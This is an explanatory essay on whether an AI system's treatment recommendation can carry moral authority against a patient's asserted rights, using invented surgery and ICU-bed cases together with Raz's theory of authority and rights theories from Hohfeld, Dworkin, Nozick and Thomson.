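# When an AI's Recommendation Conflicts with a Person's Rights: Should the AI Have Moral Authority?

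## The question and two cases that raise it

Hospitals and transplant services use computer systems that predict how patients will fare under each available option and then rank the options. A *recommendation* is such a system's output about what should be done. It usually names the option with the highest *expected benefit*, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A conflict arises when the person affected says that nobody may do to them what the top-ranked option involves. Moral philosophers have long argued over whether a large enough benefit can justify overriding a right, and political philosophers over when one party's instruction gives another a duty to comply. An AI system raises both questions because it may predict outcomes better than the doctor or the patient but holds no office that entitles it to decide.

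### Two invented cases

Ben and Ana are invented, and so are their numbers.

In the refusal case, Ben has a disease that surgery could treat. He is competent, meaning he understands his condition and can make his own decisions. An AI system estimates that with surgery he has a 0.9 chance of surviving and would then live 20 more years, which gives 0.9 × 20 = 18 expected life-years. Without surgery he has a 0.5 chance of surviving and would then live 16 years, which gives 0.5 × 16 = 8. The system recommends surgery, but Ben declines and asserts a right to refuse.

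In the transfer case, Ana occupies an intensive-care bed. She has a 0.5 chance of surviving and would then live 10 years, so she has 5 expected life-years. Two other patients could use the bed one after the other in the time Ana would need it. Each has a 0.7 chance of surviving and would then live 10 years, so they have 7 expected life-years each, or 14 in total. Anyone who does not get the bed will die. The system recommends moving Ana out, and she asserts a right not to be removed.

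In Ben's case, what is good for him conflicts with what he chooses. If he refuses, he gives up ten of his own expected years, and nobody else loses anything. In Ana's case, the conflict is between her and other people. She gains nothing from the transfer and loses all she has, but if she stays, two other people each lose seven expected years, and they presumably want the bed as much as she does. What the patient wants is therefore a weaker argument in her case than in Ben's. *Rationing and triage of admissions to intensive care* makes this distinction: a patient with a high enough priority for a bed may refuse it, but a patient with a low priority does not move up the list by wanting it.

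That rule applies to patients seeking admission, but Ana is already in the bed. In their COVID-19 guidelines, medical bodies disagreed about whether this matters. Dufner (2021) recounts in *Withdrawal of intensive care during times of severe scarcity* that Italian intensive-care physicians applied the same criteria to new arrivals and to patients under treatment. The Swiss guideline set a much higher bar for withdrawing treatment than for withholding it, and the German National Ethics Council regarded withdrawal as formally illegal. Dufner doubts that a doctor's loyalty to an existing patient can decide the matter, since doctors already accept limits on that loyalty when they allocate organs. She proposes a compromise in which hospitals would continue treatment at lower survival prospects than they would require for a new admission. Whether Ana, at 0.5, would keep the bed over a newcomer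 at 0.7 depends on how large a difference is allowed, which someone has to decide.

For a time, German law supported a claim like Ana's. A statute of December 2022 forbade doctors to take intensive care from one patient to give it to another, but the Federal Constitutional Court struck it down in an order published in November 2025. According to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025), the court found that the federal legislature lacked the power to regulate triage, without examining the substance of the rule. The ruling therefore does not reject a claim like Ana's.

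A real patient was in a position close to hers. Joanna Smolenski, a clinical ethicist, describes his case in The Hastings Center's *Involuntary Withdrawal*. Doctors put RD, a 32-year-old with COVID pneumonia, on ECMO, a scarce machine that does the work of the heart and lungs, until they could assess him for a lung transplant. A committee then ruled out the transplant. RD was awake, able to make his own decisions and content to stay on the machine, and he was alarmed that doctors might disconnect him without his consent. The hospital was routinely turning away other patients who needed ECMO, about 90% of whom would die. Its ethics committee declined to endorse disconnecting him, largely because he could decide for himself. He died a few weeks later, when a clot formed in the ECMO circuit.

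No AI system took part. The committee considered whether further treatment was medically inappropriate for RD, a narrower question than the one Ana raises. The series editors, Georgina Campelia and Thomas Cunningham, defend the decision but call the outcome a failure of justice towards the patients who went without. They suggest that policy made in advance may resolve such conflicts better than decisions at the bedside. An allocation algorithm is one form such a policy can take.

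### Rights and authority

An *asserted right* is a right a person claims to have, whether or not the claim is sound. A *valid right* is one the person does have, so other people owe the corresponding duty. Philosophers call this kind of right a claim-right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) uses property as an example: if a piece of land is mine to use, others have a duty not to interfere with my using it. If Ben's right is valid, the surgeon has a duty not to operate, and if Ana's is valid, the staff have a duty to leave her where she is. Ben's claim has more support than Ana's. Smolenski calls it close to canonical in medical ethics that capable patients set their own goals of care, whereas the pandemic guidelines show no such agreement about Ana. Theories of rights differ over which asserted rights are valid and over what, if anything, can outweigh a valid one.

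*Authority* also has two meanings that are easily confused. An *epistemic authority* (the encyclopedia's term is "theoretical authority") is a source whose word is a good reason to believe something, as a doctor's diagnosis is a reason for a patient to believe they are ill. A *practical authority* can give people a duty to do something by telling them to do it. For example, when a legislature sets a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, drivers have a duty to keep to it, as they would if the legislature had chosen 50 instead. Most theorists say that such a duty is content-independent, meaning that it comes from who issued the directive and does not depend on the merits of the particular number.

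If the system's survival estimates are excellent, it is an epistemic authority on Ben's chances, and he would be foolish to ignore the 0.9. It would be a practical authority over him only if he had a duty to have the surgery because the system recommended it. A more ambitious epistemic claim, which still falls short of practical authority, is that a system could be a reliable source on right and wrong as well as on survival. The encyclopedia notes that some philosophers find the idea of practical authority incoherent and regard political authorities as, at best, experts on what duties people already have. Someone who takes that view of governments could take it of machines too. But a system's accuracy about survival doesn't support the claim that it is reliable about morality, since the two are different subjects.

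### People choose what the system adds up

The figures 18, 8, 14 and 5 each combine a prediction with a decision about what to count. DeVita, in *Can Artificial Intelligence Make High-Stakes Decisions?*, separates the factual dimension of such decisions, which includes diagnosis and prognosis, from the moral dimension, which concerns how people are treated and what others owe them. The probabilities in Ana's case belong to the factual dimension. Whoever built or commissioned the system made moral choices when they had it count years of life, treat every year as equal, add years across people and give no weight to who already has the bed.

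"Benefit" alone has several meanings in intensive care. Dufner distinguishes a sufficient chance of benefiting, an ordering by chance of survival, and the largest total of extra life-years. With Ana's original numbers the second and third of these agree that she should go. Make her younger, so that she would live 30 years if she survived, and leave everything else alone:

| What the system counts | Ana keeps the bed | The two others get it | Result |
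|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a patient has a sufficient chance (say 0.4), then who came first | Qualifies, came first | Qualify, came later | Ana stays |
| Expected number of survivors | 0.5 | 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4 | Ana goes |
| Expected life-years | 0.5 × 30 = 15 | 7 + 7 = 14 | Ana stays |
| Expected life-years, ignoring any after the fifth | 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 | 3.5 + 3.5 = 7 | Ana goes |

Every row uses the same medical predictions, but adding years across people is a further choice. In the original case, Ana has 5 years and each of the other two people has 7, so she is two years behind each of them. The gap is nine years only if the other two people's years are added together, although no one person would live through that total. If Ana had 8 years, she would be ahead of each of the others individually but still behind their combined 14.

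The five-year cut-off in the last row comes from the UK's liver allocation scheme. In 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ allocation in the UK, began to match livers to adult patients nationally. It expected the change to produce more life-years and fewer deaths on the waiting list, according to its *National Liver Offering Scheme*. The scheme ranks patients by a Transplant Benefit Score. The organisation's November 2021 methods paper, the *National Liver Offering Scheme* update, defines the score as estimated five-year survival after a transplant from the specific donor, minus estimated five-year survival on the waiting list.

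*Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, by Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, explains that the developers chose the five-year period because they lacked data for longer ones. But this means a patient who would gain forty years from a liver is credited with five at most. Younger patients also tend to survive longer without a transplant, so the difference between their estimated survival with and without one is smaller, and they rank lower. A patient group pointed this out in 2015, before the scheme began. PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025) quotes a finding that some older patients who were too well to meet the minimum criteria for a transplant had a higher predicted benefit than many urgently ill younger patients.

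NHS Blood and Transplant disputes the strongest form of the complaint, that no young adult can reach the top of the ranking. In a reply that Narayanan and colleagues print, it says that 133 people aged 17 to 39 received livers through the score over three financial years, and a further 285 by other routes. These figures refute that claim but leave open whether the cap lowers young adults' ranking. Narayanan and colleagues accept that the scheme saves more lives than its predecessor, though they suspect that the better assessment of need, or the move to a national list, explains the gain. People ranked by a system can have reason to contest its objective even when it improves on the previous one.

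Committees have continued to make choices about how the score is calculated. A working group of eight, named in the 2021 paper, compared 14 simulations by deaths and removals from the list, by how often liver-cancer patients ranked first, and by total life-years across the population. In May 2023, after committee discussions, the service set the factor for whether a patient was in hospital to zero, although it was statistically significant, according to a later monitoring report from NHS Blood and Transplant. The service has since completed a review of the scheme, and the changes will be implemented, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Medical Director Bulletin*.

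A post on BMJ's blog site argues that algorithms are useful partly because they require people to state their values and how much weight each should have. Narayanan and colleagues agree that a written rule allows a debate that doctors' informal judgement never did. But they worry that automation favours whatever is easy to calculate, and life-years are easier to calculate than what a person deserves or has a right to.

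Ben's figures also involve hidden choices. Surgery gives him both a better chance of surviving and more years if he does, so if only years count, it ranks higher however cautious he is about risk. But if he expects surgery to leave him so disabled that a year afterwards is worth less to him than four-ninths of a year without it, the 18 for surgery falls below the 8 for refusal. Or he may have a religious objection that can't be expressed as a number of years. McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, discusses Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that generated cancer treatment recommendations, and argues that medicine risks sliding back into paternalism when the value judgements in such a system are fixed and hidden. She thinks a system that took in each patient's values could do the opposite. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, reports that some diagnostic systems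 recommend follow-up whenever the probability of disease passes a set threshold, but show the doctor neither the probability nor the threshold, even though avoiding an unnecessary operation matters most to some patients.

### Three separate questions

What ought to be done is a separate question from who is entitled to decide. A friend may think that Ben is making a terrible mistake and still think that only Ben is entitled to decide. At RD's hospital, nobody could withdraw life support over a patient's objection without the ethics committee's endorsement. The committee's power did not depend on predicting survival better than the intensive-care doctors. The German statute tied entitlement more closely to expertise, since it generally required two doctors with at least two years' experience in intensive care to examine the patients independently and agree.

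A further question is what the machine's recommendation adds to either answer. If Ben's surgeon already has the 0.9 and the 0.5, the recommendation adds only a multiplication and someone's decision to count years. If she lacks those figures, it may be valuable evidence. Neither possibility alone gives Ben a duty to comply. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) examines disagreements between a doctor's plan and a system's recommendation. TORCH's *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine* doubts that superior accuracy can settle every such dispute, because medical decisions involve values as well as facts. In Ben's and Ana's cases, the person who disagrees is the patient, whose body or life is at stake. Whether complying would also give the machine *moral standing* depends on the sense of that phrase, which can mean being owed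 consideration, being answerable for conduct, or being entitled to direct others.

There are four competing answers to these questions. The first is that people should let a more reliable judge's verdict replace their own weighing of the reasons, an idea that draws on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of authority. The second, held by defenders of rights, is that a valid right limits what may be done to its holder, whoever or whatever makes the decision. The third grants that a machine may know better but denies that knowing better gives anyone a right to command. The fourth is that AI systems should take part in moral deliberation only as advisers, while people weigh the advice alongside everything else and remain free to reject it.

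## The case for following the more reliable judge

Anyone who wants to act rightly has a reason to follow a judge who is right more often than they are, and that reason seems to apply when the judge is an AI system. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) include better moral reasoning than humans among the reasons often given for building machines that reason morally, though they criticise those reasons. Someone who accepts this reason must still say what people should do with the superior machine.

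### What earlier writers proposed

In *Towards the Ethical Robot*, Gips (1991) listed what a robot would need to choose actions by their consequences: a description of the world, a list of possible actions, a way to predict the result of each, and a way to score the results. The robot would calculate each score by multiplying each person's well-being by a weight and adding up the products. An egoist gives himself a weight of 1 and everyone else 0, while a utilitarian gives everyone the same weight. The system in Ana's case uses equal weights, with life-years as a proxy for well-being.

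Gips saw a "tremendous problem of measurement" in predicting well-being in a form that could be added up or even compared across people, and he thought systems of moral rules offered more hope. He pointed out that a robot, unlike most people, could live as a moral saint, but he wondered whether we would like the consequences. He suggested that a robot able to reason ethically might serve best as an adviser. He called the paper speculative, and it does not argue for handing decisions over to robots.

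Dietrich's *Homo Sapiens 2.0* (2011) makes a far more radical proposal. He argues that evolution left humans with strong preferences for their kin, their group and mating, that these preferences produce abuse, racism and rape, and that education can't remove them. Since morality requires us to improve and we can't improve enough, he concludes that we should build machines that have sympathy for others without our evolutionary inheritance, and then bring about our own extinction. The machines would replace humans, so there would be nobody left for them to advise or command.

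Dietrich's premise that such machines would be our moral superiors could still support deference, but his argument for it is weak. He reasons that humans are conscious machines with human-level intelligence, so a machine built with human-level intelligence would almost certainly be conscious too, and would feel sympathy once it understood that others matter. But the human example shows at most that a conscious, sympathetic machine is possible.

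Nick Bostrom's principle of epistemic deference comes closest to the view at issue. A wiki entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, cites his book *Superintelligence* (2014) and summarises the principle as a rule of thumb that humanity should defer to a superintelligence's opinion whenever feasible, because its beliefs are more likely to be true than ours. The principle appears in the book's thirteenth chapter, which another entry, Pablo's *Indirect normativity*, lists as reading on how to specify an AI's values indirectly, for instance as what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. That is a question about designing a future system, which is quite different from a decision about a hospital patient.

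The principle also covers only opinions, so it would make a superintelligence an epistemic authority but not a practical one. Whether deference should extend to moral opinions depends on what ethics is. Bostrom writes in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in moral thinking "to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit", and adds that its designers would have to specify its original motivations. Greater intelligence gives no advantage on any moral questions that are not about finding out what is true.

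### Raz's service conception

Getting from better beliefs to a duty to comply takes a further argument, and Joseph Raz supplied the best-known one. He was writing about governments and other human authorities. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks how anyone could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, the *service conception*, is that an authority is legitimate when it helps the people under it do what they already have reason to do. The theory has three main parts.

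According to the *dependence thesis*, an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs and that bear on what they do in the circumstances. For example, people already have a reason to contribute a fair share to the common good, and a tax authority works out what that share is.

Under the *normal justification thesis*, A normally has legitimate authority over B if B would probably comply better with the reasons B already has by accepting A's directives as binding and trying to follow them than by trying to follow those reasons directly. This test applies to one person and one kind of decision at a time, which makes authority piecemeal, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. An AI system could have authority over a trainee but not over an experienced surgeon who does better alone, and it could have authority on drug doses but not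 on whether to operate.

According to the *preemption thesis*, an authority's directive replaces the reasons that the authority was meant to consider, so people no longer act on their own weighing of them. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, gives the example of a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. A member who thinks a slide would do no harm shouldn't weigh that opinion against the rule, because the board has already considered the harms and benefits. Placani compares this with a court case that the parties can't reopen after the verdict. In Raz's terms, the rule gives members a reason to keep slides out and an *exclusionary reason*, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons and defeats them "not by weight but by kind".

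A directive excludes every reason within its scope and none outside it, regardless of how weighty those reasons are. A manager's instruction can exclude the objection that another task would be more efficient, but it might not exclude the objection that the work is dangerous or immoral.

Suppose a system with authority over Ben directed him to have the surgery. His worry that surgery is too risky would no longer count against having it, because the directive already reflects the risk. His religious objection would still count, because a total of life-years doesn't include it. If the system's designers reply that they meant the total to cover everything that matters, then they built a system that omits one of Ben's reasons, and its directives fail the dependence thesis.

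Raz's theory also applies to directives, in which an authority imposes duties by expressing an intention to impose them. A ranking on a screen does not express that intention. If a hospital orders its staff to follow the ranking, the hospital is the authority, and the system's accuracy is one reason to accept the hospital's authority.

In Ana's case, the directive would go to the staff. They have reasons to save lives and to treat similar patients alike, but they would treat similar patients inconsistently if every shift used its own judgement. Raz regarded the ability to secure coordination as a major source of political authority, perhaps the main one. His view supports a common rule for the intensive-care unit, although a committee could supply that rule just as well as a machine.

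The staff could have a duty to comply with a system even if Ana does not. Under the normal justification thesis, a system's authority over someone depends on the reasons that apply to that person. The staff have reason to use the bed for as many people as they can, but whether Ana has a duty to die so that two strangers may live is part of the dispute.

Even over the staff, the AI's authority depends on whether it counts all their reasons. If Ana's right is valid, those reasons include a duty to leave her where she is, so a system that ignores this duty doesn't count them all. In *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority*, a set of slides for a talk, the legal scholar Hugo Cyr tests Raz's theses on algorithmic tools. He asks what such a system has been trained to optimise, and raises wrongly coded rules, biased data and missing data as further problems for the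 dependence thesis. A system may pursue its target very accurately and still fail the thesis because the target leaves out something that matters.

### The track-record argument

Preemption can look irrational because it requires people to ignore relevant facts that are in front of them. The usual defence is that people who keep reopening the question do worse over time. This argument goes back to Raz, and the philosopher Linda Zagzebski extended it to beliefs.

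Suppose a machine answers 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, a person answers 70% correctly, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is right. Out of 100 questions, the machine alone is right on 0.9 × 0.3 × 100 = 27, and the person alone is right on 0.1 × 0.7 × 100 = 7. The machine is therefore right in 27 of their 34 disagreements, or about 79%.

| What the person does when they disagree | Correct answers out of 100 |
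|---|---|
| Always keeps their own answer | 70 |
| Tosses a coin | 80 |
| Overrides the machine in a quarter of the cases, at random | 85 |
| Always follows the machine | 90 |
| Overrides it in 8 cases and is right in 6 of them | 94 |
| Overrides it only when it is wrong | 97 |

The result doesn't depend much on the assumption that the errors are independent. With the same two accuracy rates, the machine does worst in disagreements when it and the person never err on the same question, and even then it is right in 30 out of 40, or 75%. If the person errs wherever the machine does, the machine is right in every disagreement.

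These numbers support following the machine. They give less support to preemption as such, because a person who treated the machine's answer as a *contributory reason*, one to weigh along with others, could do equally well. If she knew only the two answers and the two accuracy rates, correct weighing would favour the machine in every disagreement, and she too would score 90. Preemption does better only if people weigh badly, for instance by trusting their own opinion more than its accuracy justifies. Raz had this in mind when, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he mentioned the limits of his own knowledge and the danger that bias would affect his judgement.

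The person's own answer is still worth having. When she and the machine agree, they are right in 63 of 66 cases, or about 95%, but when they disagree, the machine is right in only 79%. If she stopped forming her own view, she would have to treat every answer as 90% likely to be right, and would lose a warning about which cases deserve a second look.

Overriding the machine improves decisions when the person can identify cases in which it is more likely wrong than right. In an ordinary disagreement, the odds are 27 to 7 against her. To overcome those odds, whatever prompts her to override must occur about four times as often when the machine is wrong as when it is right (27 ÷ 7 ≈ 3.9). Knowing a relevant fact that the machine lacked often meets that standard, but a strong feeling of confidence may not. If a nurse has just heard that another hospital can take both patients who are waiting for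 Ana's bed, there is no longer a reason to move Ana, and the nurse should say so.

Raz allows this. He holds that people should depart from a rule only in clear cases, so that they don't have to deliberate every time. The nurse's case is clear because she can name the missing fact without redoing the whole calculation.

Ben may be in a similar position. If he knows how little a year of disability after surgery would be worth to him, he has information that the system never received, and he is the better judge on that subject. But if he can't believe that his chance of surviving surgery is as high as 0.9, he is setting his own forecast against a more accurate one, and the table shows what people lose by doing that.

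Over time, deferring to the machine could make the case for deference look stronger even if the machine did not improve. Cyr lists complacency, loss of situational awareness and skill degradation among the possible effects of automation. If years of deference lowered the person's accuracy from 70% to 60%, the machine would be right in 36 out of 42 disagreements, about 86%. People might also lose the ability to notice the exceptions. A hospital that wants the 94 in the table has to keep its staff in practice, even if that takes time.

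A larger difficulty is that establishing a track record requires an independent way to tell which answers were right. Hospitals can compare survival predictions with what happened to patients, but nobody can check in the same way whether Ana ought to have lost her bed. A developer could compare the system's moral verdicts with those of a panel of ethicists, but a perfect score would show only that the system agreed with the panel. People who dispute the panel's view of Ana's right would have no reason to be persuaded by that score. So nobody could measure the 90% for moral verdicts without first settling the kind of question that Ana's case raises.

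### Decisions that people should make for themselves

Raz thinks that doing better by following someone can give that person authority only on matters where it is better to conform to reason than to decide for oneself. He calls this the *independence condition*. Its main purpose, Kirby explains in *The Service Conception* (2017), is to recognise the value of autonomy. On Raz's view, autonomous people help to determine what is valuable for them through their projects, commitments and relationships. So a directive that improved the result could still take away something that mattered more.

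The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the condition with a team of government psychologists who could direct a man called Alf to better friendships than he would choose for himself, though it might still be better for Alf to choose. It suggests the same answer to Stephen Darwall's objection that a client who would profit by obeying a financial adviser has no duty to obey. By contrast, Placani's yacht-club member doesn't care about water toys, so she gives up almost nothing by leaving the rule to the board.

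Ben's choice is much closer to Alf's. It concerns his body, how long he lives and perhaps his religion, so this is where Raz's theory protects him best. But that protection depends on weighing the value of deciding for oneself against the value of deciding well, and refusing lowers Ben's life expectancy by ten years. Placani argues that people may be unable to compare these two values. If Ben can't say whether ten more years of life outweigh making the decision himself, he can't establish that the independence condition is met, or therefore that the system has authority over him. A defender of Ben's right to refuse would not make it depend on that comparison.

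The condition gives Ana less support, because her decision to stay would also determine whether two other people live, and they have their own projects and commitments. If autonomy is the reason for letting people decide for themselves, it is hard to see why Ana's autonomy should settle the matter for all three.

Cyr extends the idea from individuals to groups. He argues that for some decisions, being right matters less than being "our decisions", being made by a responsible moral agent, or coming from deliberation that took the meaning of the issue seriously. A community might see the rule for intensive-care beds this way, and so use a system to predict survival but insist on choosing for itself whether to add up years across patients. Cyr adds that no issue is inherently of this kind, because people decide to treat it so. A hospital could therefore see bed allocation as logistics while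 a patient sees it as a judgement on whose life counts, and his distinction doesn't determine which of them is right.

### Knowing that an authority is legitimate

A machine might satisfy all these conditions without the people under it being able to tell. Raz wrote in 2006 that an authority's legitimacy must be knowable to its subjects, since otherwise their belief in it would be "haphazard" and they couldn't reliably use the authority to act better. Legitimacy is knowable in this sense if an inquiry suited to the importance of the matter would reveal it.

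Kirby argues that Raz's writings conflict on whether subjects must reliably believe an authority to be legitimate. Some passages imply that they must, which lets Raz say that a person who obeys still relies on their own judgement, because they have judged whom to follow. Elsewhere Raz upholds the authority of governments over citizens who reject the principles behind it, and writes that laws bind people whether or not they agree. Kirby considers the reply that such citizens could come to see the justification if they inquired, partly by relying on other people's testimony. He answers that long inquiry into questions such as abortion has only entrenched disagreement. He thinks Raz has to choose between preserving the subject's self-reliance and allowing governments to act on contested views of the good life.

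Placani's main objection is that even if a subject knows they would do better by following an authority, this gives them a reason to act as if it were legitimate, but no reason to believe that it is. People can act on a claim without believing it, as scientists do when they work with a theory they don't think is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar objection from Darwall using Raz's account of duty. On that account, to have a duty just is to have a reason that applies whatever the person wants and that replaces competing reasons. A legitimate directive supplies such a reason, so the person is bound by a duty and isn't merely acting as if they were. This answer works for those who accept Raz's account, but that account is part of what Darwall disputes.

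The dispute matters more when the authority is a system that few people can inspect. Cyr imagines a defender of preemption saying that nobody should have to check the reasons behind an authority's decision. He replies that procedural fairness may require an explanation that people can understand. Both points have some merit, because checking an authority's credentials once is different from reopening every decision it makes. A patient doesn't need to follow the calculation behind a survival estimate if the hospital can show how accurate past estimates were. But a record of accurate predictions doesn't show what the system counts as a benefit. If the developer keeps that secret, nobody outside can tell whether the recommendations rest on the patient's own reasons, as the dependence thesis requires.

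Ben can ask his surgeon how accurate the estimates have been and whether the system considered anything besides length of life. The answers might give him equally good reasons to trust the 0.9 figure and to disregard the recommendation.

Ana may have only hours, and more information might not help her. Suppose she learns exactly how the system works and still rejects adding up years across patients. If authority requires that subjects be able to reach a justified belief in it, the system has no authority over her. The same may be true of almost any rule for allocating beds, since somebody who loses by it could reject it after honest inquiry. If authority has no such requirement, the rule could bind her even though she has examined it and thinks it wrong, and Raz could no longer say that she relies on her own judgement when she obeys.

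## The case that rights bind whoever decides

Raz asks whether people would do better by following an authority, but defenders of rights think that what anyone may do to Ana or Ben doesn't depend on how good the decision-maker is. If Ana has a valid right to keep her bed, a doctor needs more than an accurate estimate to justify moving her, whether the doctor, a committee or an AI system suggested it. The same is true of operating on Ben, so on this view his protection doesn't depend on Raz's independence condition.

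### Claims and the duties that go with them

In a 1913 article, the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld argued that lawyers used the word "right" for four different relations between people. He named each one and matched it with its effect on the other person.

| Position | What it means | Effect on the other person | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Someone owes me an action, or owes it to me to refrain | They have a duty | The surgeon must not operate on Ben without his consent |
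| Privilege | I have no duty to refrain | They have no claim that I refrain | Ben may leave the hospital |
| Power | I can change someone's claims or duties | Their position is open to change | By consenting, Ben releases the surgeon from her duty |
| Immunity | Someone can't change my position | They lack the power to do so | The hospital can't cancel Ben's claim by writing a new policy |

Suppose Ana has only a privilege to stay. She does nothing wrong by refusing to cooperate, but neither do the staff if they move her. They have a duty to leave her where she is only if she has a claim. And if the hospital can rewrite its bed policy that morning, she may lose her claim by the afternoon unless she also has an immunity.

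*The Nature and Value of Rights* (Feinberg, 1970) describes claims in much the same way but adds that the claim comes before the duty. The surgeon has a duty because she owes something to Ben. Ben can therefore insist on his claim, complain if she ignores it, or release her from the duty. This makes it odd to give his right a fixed negative weight in a calculation, since he can reduce that weight to zero by consenting. A prediction that he would live longer does not release the surgeon from her duty.

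Some philosophers doubted that every right holds against someone. H. J. McCloskey argued that his right to life could not be a list of claims against an endless number of people, many of them not yet born. Feinberg saw nothing wrong with such a list, because a right against interference can give hundreds of millions of people a duty that each can fulfil by not interfering. If Ana's right is of this kind, replacing the committee with an AI system does not change it. Whoever would disconnect her already has a duty not to, so nobody needs to settle whether software can have duties.

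### Trumps, side constraints and infringements

Hohfeld's scheme leaves open how much benefit, if any, would justify acting against a claim. Ronald Dworkin, in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), called individual rights political trumps. For Dworkin, a person has a right when a goal of the whole community, such as better public health, isn't a good enough reason to deny them something or impose a loss on them. A right must withstand routine administrative goals, but an especially urgent goal or someone else's right may defeat it. A hospital that moved Ana to save money would be pursuing a routine goal. Saving two lives may be urgent enough to defeat her right, so calling it a trump doesn't settle her case.

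Dworkin wanted rights to act as trumps partly because a calculation designed to satisfy as many preferences as possible includes people's preferences about how others should fare, such as a wish that a despised group should get less. This objection is relevant to systems that learn from public opinion. DeVita describes a proposal to train systems partly on surveys of moral judgements, for instance about who should get a kidney first, and to correct the data for bias. Its proponents would exclude race, gender and religion, but they regard alcohol abuse as a controversial factor. If respondents simply dislike heavy drinkers and the designers don't correct for it, a drinker could be denied a kidney because of that dislike.

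Robert Nozick gave rights a stricter form in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He treated them as *side constraints*, which limit what people may do in pursuit of any goal, rather than as goals to promote. He argued for this on the grounds that people lead separate lives. Someone who endures an operation to avoid years of pain gets the benefit herself, but if Ana dies so that two others can live, she loses 5 years and the others gain 14. Nozick left open whether these constraints may be violated to avoid "catastrophic moral horror".

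Even if rights are side constraints, Ana may not have the right she asserts. The rights Nozick defended mostly protect people and their property from interference. On his view, her claim to the bed could depend on the terms of her admission. If the hospital had reserved the power to take the bed back, using that power might not violate any constraint.

Judith Jarvis Thomson (1990), in *The Realm of Rights*, distinguishes infringing a claim from violating it. A person infringes a claim by failing to give its holder what it requires, and violates it only if that failure is wrong. In an example of Feinberg's, a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into an empty cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. He is justified, but he still owes the owner compensation, which would be hard to explain if the emergency had cancelled the owner's right.

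Doctors could likewise be justified in moving Ana and still owe her an explanation and the best care still available. They should also have looked for another bed first. They get no reminder of these duties from a ranking that shows only the best option.

### Putting a number on Ana's right

Designers could try to include Ana's right in the calculation as a weight. Suppose it counts as *w* life-years against moving her. Moving her then scores 14 − *w* and leaving her scores 5, so the recommendation changes in her favour when *w* exceeds 9. But if *n* patients could use the bed one after another, each with 7 expected life-years, moving her scores 7*n* − *w*. With a weight of 100, she keeps the bed if there are up to 14 patients, the scores tie at 15, and she loses it at 16. A larger weight only raises the number of patients needed to outweigh her right.

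A side constraint has no such number. A right with a *threshold* lies between the two because it rules out the transfer only until the gain is large enough. The table compares a modest weight with a high threshold and a constraint.

| Other patients who could use the bed | Net gain in life-years from moving Ana | Weight of 20 | Threshold of 100 | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | Stays | Stays | Stays |
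| 4 | 23 | Goes | Stays | Stays |
| 16 | 107 | Goes | Goes | Stays |
| 1,000 | 6,995 | Goes | Goes | Stays |

In a single decision about one person, a weight of 100 would give the same result as the threshold of 100. The results can differ when someone makes many decisions at once. Suppose a health authority runs the system in twelve hospitals, each with a patient like Ana. Each transfer gains 9 life-years, but together they gain 108, which is over the threshold. With weights, the authority would have to compare those 108 years with twelve rights worth 1,200 in total. A defender of thresholds can stop the combined gain from overriding the patients' rights by requiring the gain to exceed the threshold separately for each person whose right is at stake. Without that requirement, patients would have less protection simply because the authority decided their cases together.

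Thomson places a stricter limit on what can override a claim: gains to different people may not be added together. Each waiting patient would gain only two years more from the bed than Ana would, and that difference stays the same however many people are waiting. On Thomson's view, Ana therefore keeps the bed in every row of the table. She might still lose it to a single patient who stood to gain sixty years, which a strict constraint would never allow.

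Each approach has a drawback. Few people can accept that a thousand patients should die to keep one person in her bed for a short time, so the constraint looks too strict at the bottom of the table. A threshold avoids that result, but its defenders must explain why one more life-year should make the transfer permissible. The weight looks more flexible, but somebody has to choose it. A designer decides against Ana by setting *w* at 8 and in her favour by setting it at 10, and survival data cannot show which value is correct. In either case, the hospital could truthfully tell her that the system had taken her right into account.

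So far the right has been valid. Suppose the staff think there is only a 50% chance that it is. If they discount the weight accordingly, the right counts for 0.5*w*, and Ana stays only if *w* exceeds 18. At 10%, *w* must exceed 90.

Constraints are hard to apply when we doubt whether a right is valid. If violating a valid right counts as infinitely bad, even a 1% chance that the right is valid outweighs any number of lives, and anyone could block a decision by asserting a barely plausible right. If the waiting patients also asserted one, the staff couldn't permissibly do anything.

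Frank Jackson and Michael Smith (2006) raised a difficulty for the obvious repair, which is to forbid an action only when the chance of violating a right is above some limit, say 10%. Suppose two patients have signed consent forms, and each form has an independent 8% chance of being invalid. The rule permits a surgeon to operate on either patient but not on both, because the chance that at least one operation violates a right is 1 − 0.92², or about 15%. Someone who believes in strict constraints still needs an account of how to act under doubt, since decisions in hospitals usually involve some.

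### What an assertion achieves

Most patients who assert a right at the bedside can't prove they have it. Feinberg argues that the assertion still matters, because a claim with at least minimal plausibility entitles its holder to "a fair hearing and consideration", though not yet to the thing claimed. He holds that a person can have a claim that turns out not to be valid, much as a grand jury can find enough evidence for a trial that ends in acquittal.

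He adds that claims differ in strength, but that no right is more of a right than another. In the arithmetic above, a stronger claim raises the probability that the right is valid, but not *w*, the right's weight if it is valid. A 10% chance of a right that weighs 90 and a 90% chance of a right that weighs 10 both come to 9, but the staff have good reason to investigate the first further before they do something irreversible, while more inquiry into the second is unlikely to change much.

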